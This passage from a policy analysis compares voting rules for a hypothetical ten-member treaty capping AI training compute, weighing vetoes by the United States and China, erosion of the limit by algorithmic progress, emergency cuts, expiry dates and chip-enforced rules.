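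### Who belongs to the first group

The double majority gives the United States and China a veto each only because their group has two members. Suppose the treaty moves two of the other eight members into that group and still requires seven votes in all and a majority of each group. At least three of the four members in the first group and four of the six in the second must then vote yes. The first group can reach its majority in 5 ways and the second in 22, so 110 voting patterns pass (10.7%).

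The capacity to act has barely changed, but neither power can block a proposal without a partner in the group of four. A proposal that splits the two powers can still pass if both new members and at least four of the remaining six support it.

The next table compares the rules by each member's power to prevent action, which is the share of passing proposals it could defeat. The last column gives the chance that a widely supported proposal passes, assuming each member, including the two powers, has an 80% chance of voting yes.

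| Rule | Power to prevent, either power | Power to prevent, each other member | Chance of passing with wide support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state council | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Weighted vote at 85%, or double majority with two in the first group | 100% | 38% | 60% |
| Both powers plus four | 100% | 21% | 63% |
| Six of ten | 33% | 33% | 97% |
| Double majority with four in the first group | 60% | 60% in the first group, 45% in the second | 74% |

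When support is wide, giving the other eight a blocking vote stops few additional proposals, because one of the two vetoes already stops most of those that fail. Enlarging the first group removes those vetoes, so the chance of passing rises to 74%.

For both powers, the most important part of such a treaty would therefore be the list of states in the first group. If the two new members are American allies, the United States and its allies have the three votes they need and can outvote China in the group meant to protect it. If each power brings in one loyal partner, each pair can block a decision with two of the four votes, which restores the vetoes as long as the partners stay loyal. If a single neutral state is added instead, it has the deciding vote in the group whenever the two powers disagree.

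Negotiators could use a criterion instead of a list of names, but the choice of criterion would be just as contentious. A group of the states that train the largest models might contain only the two powers. A group of the states that make chipmaking machines would include the Netherlands and Japan, and a group of the most populous states would include India. The treaty would also have to specify whether membership changes when the figures change. The 1994 seabed agreement fixed the date for identifying the largest economy, which keeps one seat American. The European Union, by contrast, gained its joint veto over Montreal adjustments by admitting more members.

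### When an unchanged limit grows weaker

If the vote fails, the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, but each year developers learn to get more out of the same computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. A limit set between the two amounts would have banned Grok 4 and allowed GPT-5.

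The low estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages, and estimates a factor of 16 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that a factor of ten or more is possible, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

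| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What a run at 10^24 FLOP can match after two years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Time until the limit is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10× | 10^26 | 12 months |
| 16× | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10 months |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7 months |

These rates would be lower under an agreement that restricted research. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gains come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithmic research alone might reduce the rates less than intended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI systems that do research could increase them.

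A veto on lowering the limit therefore favours the member most willing to take risks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make this point about any system in which every approver must agree to a new rule, and add that a larger set of approvers will usually include a more risk-tolerant one. The same applies to groups that can block, so under the 85% rule the four most risk-tolerant of the eight small members could keep the limit at 10^24 even if both powers wanted to lower it.

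Thresholds can also go out of date without any veto. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend that figure when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary (ai-act-law.eu), and no single government can veto the change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the figure, although experts and governments had urged it to. This delay probably makes the rule too broad, because tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

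### Changing the default

The treaty could make the limit fall every year unless the members vote to hold it, so that a deadlock would favour the more cautious power. The original Montreal Protocol similarly made a 50% cut automatic unless a large majority voted to stop it.

A fixed schedule can be badly wrong in either direction. If the limit falls by a factor of 3 each year while efficiency improves by a factor of 10, the limit is about 37 times looser after three years. If the rates are reversed, it is about 37 times stricter. The treaty could tie the limit to measured progress, but estimates of progress vary so much that the choice of method would in effect set the limit, and members would argue over the method instead.

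#### Emergency changes

A temporary cut lets a body act before its members agree. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cut lapses after 30 days unless both powers confirm it. The treaty could instead let any six of the ten members extend the cut, while still requiring both powers to approve a permanent change. The extension would pass in 386 voting patterns, and at least one power votes no in 223 of them.

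The length of the cut matters as much as the vote. A developer with a run planned at 5 × 10^23 FLOP can wait out a 30-day cut. A six-month cut gives the members time to study a new training method and negotiate, but a power that opposes it would see six months without a veto as a serious loss. The treaty could reduce that loss by allowing only one extension for each emergency, and by letting the procedure lower the limit but never raise it.

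#### Expiry dates

Aarne and Petrie apply expiry dates to rules that chips enforce themselves. In their basic design, all the approvers sign each set of rules, which lasts for a limited period, such as three months. If no new rules arrive in time, the chips lock. To prevent a deadlock among the approvers from locking the chips, some fraction of them can extend the old rules.

If the United States and China are the only approvers, neither a one-signature rule nor a two-signature rule works well. If one signature is enough, the more risk-tolerant power can keep extending the old limit. If both are required, either power can threaten to stop every chip in both countries unless it gets what it wants. If the eight other members acted together as a third approver, two of the three signatures could extend the rules. Neither power could then shut down the system alone, but any two approvers could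 still threaten the third.

A stricter fallback would make these threats less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie describe baseline rules that would allow any small computation and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI, but not frontier research. They think these rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, and they expect major states to refuse a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. A treaty could have the same fallback without special chips if its limit dropped to a low figure whenever the members failed to renew the higher one.

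The agreement as a whole could also expire. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's precedents include New START, the American–Russian nuclear weapons treaty, which the two countries extended for five years shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

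Under a fixed term, a power that wants to resume the race only has to wait and then refuse an extension. Finke also expects developers who doubt that the parties will renew the agreement to use the time to prepare, so the rules might have to cover preparations too. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying around the expiry date. Finke's paper includes a variation that would weaken the veto on renewal by letting a chosen subset of signatories move the agreement to its next phase. In the ten-member body, six members could extend the limit, and a dissatisfied power would have to withdraw openly. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

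### Easier to tighten than to relax

The strongest argument for different majorities is that a limit that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. A strict limit delays useful models, but the members can raise it later. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress and the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. Software is easy to copy, so a state that has trained such a model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

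Suppose any six of the ten members can lower the limit, while raising it takes both powers and at least four others. Then 386 voting patterns would tighten the limit and 163 would relax it. Both powers would object, because states that train no large models could impose a limit that would affect only the powers. A compromise would be to require votes from at least one power and at least five of the other eight members for a cut, which would then pass in 279 patterns (27%). Each power could then be bound by a cut it opposed if its rival voted for it, though the limit would apply to the rival too. The power in the lead would have more reason to object, since the rival might support a cut mainly to slow it down.

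A cap on the size of each cut would reduce that risk. For example, the compromise majority could lower the limit by no more than a factor of three in any year, and larger cuts would still need both powers' consent. This follows the Montreal Protocol, where states accept binding votes on the pace of a policy they have already agreed to. Cuts of that size would keep up with progress only if the lowest estimates of its pace are right.

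Making a limit hard to raise creates other dangers. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way round the restrictions on its own chips and then withholds its signature from any change, which keeps its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows. A veto on relaxing the limit would help a cheating state in the same way, so the veto's safety depends on the inspections. A cautious member could also block a relaxation long after the original danger had passed. Finke wants the conditions for relaxation to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, but some possible conditions could be abused. If the condition were a period without harmful AI incidents, a party that wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

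Some chip designs would have the opposite effect. Aarne and Petrie discuss a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners could decline any update that took away options. This protects them from abusive new rules, but the body could never lower its limit, however much algorithms improved.

### Packages that keep both vetoes

The United States and China would probably insist on vetoes over permanent changes to the threshold in either direction. The other members could still ask for something in return. The three packages below offer them different things, and each would meet opposition.

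#### A blocking vote for the rest

The rule that needs both powers and four others lets any five of the eight other states jointly veto a decision. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar rule for chips, with the smaller states acting as one collective approver, because it may otherwise be hard to motivate them to join. When support is wide, also requiring four others lowers the chance of passing a decision only from 64% to 63%.

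The two powers would still have reasons to refuse. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so his administration would probably reject this package and any other binding body. China would worry that five of the eight might be American allies. Whoever chose the eight would have some control over the blocking vote, and the 183 UN members without a seat would want elections and rotation.

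People who fear advanced AI would object that the package lets one more group block a cut in the limit. The treaty could address this by letting the eight block only increases. The two powers could then lower the limit on their own (256 voting patterns), while raising it would need both powers and, say, at least five of the eight (93 patterns). States that have no large AI developers might accept this readily. A state with a promising AI company would not, because it could not stop the two powers from closing off its market position.

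#### Shared benefits

The two powers could instead keep all the votes and guarantee the other members computing power for permitted uses, along with technical help and money. The Multilateral Fund under the Montreal Protocol is the obvious model.

Chips are harder to share than refrigeration technology. Barnett warns that AI hardware could become impossible to track if it spreads widely, and that the spread might be effectively irreversible. Sending chips to many more countries would therefore weaken the limit they were meant to support. Renting out time in a few monitored data centres would avoid that problem, but the host could cut off a member that voted against its wishes or criticised the agreement.

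One technical remedy, which Aarne and Petrie propose as a protection against abuse, is to let any one of several states issue the licence that keeps a chip running. A third country would then lose access only if both powers and every other state with the right to issue licences refused.

Washington would object to sharing benefits with China, and perhaps also with countries through which the goods might reach China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Congress would also have to approve much of the money. Poorer members might take the benefits and still consider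 the voting rule unfair.

#### Reasons for vetoes and reviews of privileges

The third package is meant to discourage vetoes. A power that blocks a change would have to give its reasons in writing within, say, ten days, and the technical staff would publish an assessment of them. On its own this would probably achieve little, since the debates that now follow Security Council vetoes have had no visible effect on the number of vetoes. It would matter more if a poor explanation had a consequence. For instance, if the staff found that the reasons did not support a veto on tightening, six of the ten members could impose the cut for six months. The power could still prevent the cut from becoming permanent.

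Both powers would say that giving honest reasons might reveal what their laboratories can do or what their spies have learned. A confidential annex for the staff would help only if both trusted the staff. The six-month cut would also suspend the powers' veto whenever they used it, so they would fight much harder over who runs the technical staff.

The package would also include a review of the two powers' privileges every five years. If the review needs their consent to change anything, it will tend to end like the IMF's quota reviews, with the privileges intact, and the smaller members would object that it is an empty promise. If the vetoes lapse unless five of the eight members renew them, the two powers could refuse to sign, or withdraw before the first review.

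A more modest review would leave the two vetoes alone and cover other privileges, such as the right to place inspectors at other countries' training runs, the appointment of the technical staff and the seats of the eight. Changes to these could pass by a double majority whose first group had four members. Neither power could then block a change alone, so each would want to settle who the other two members were before agreeing to any review.
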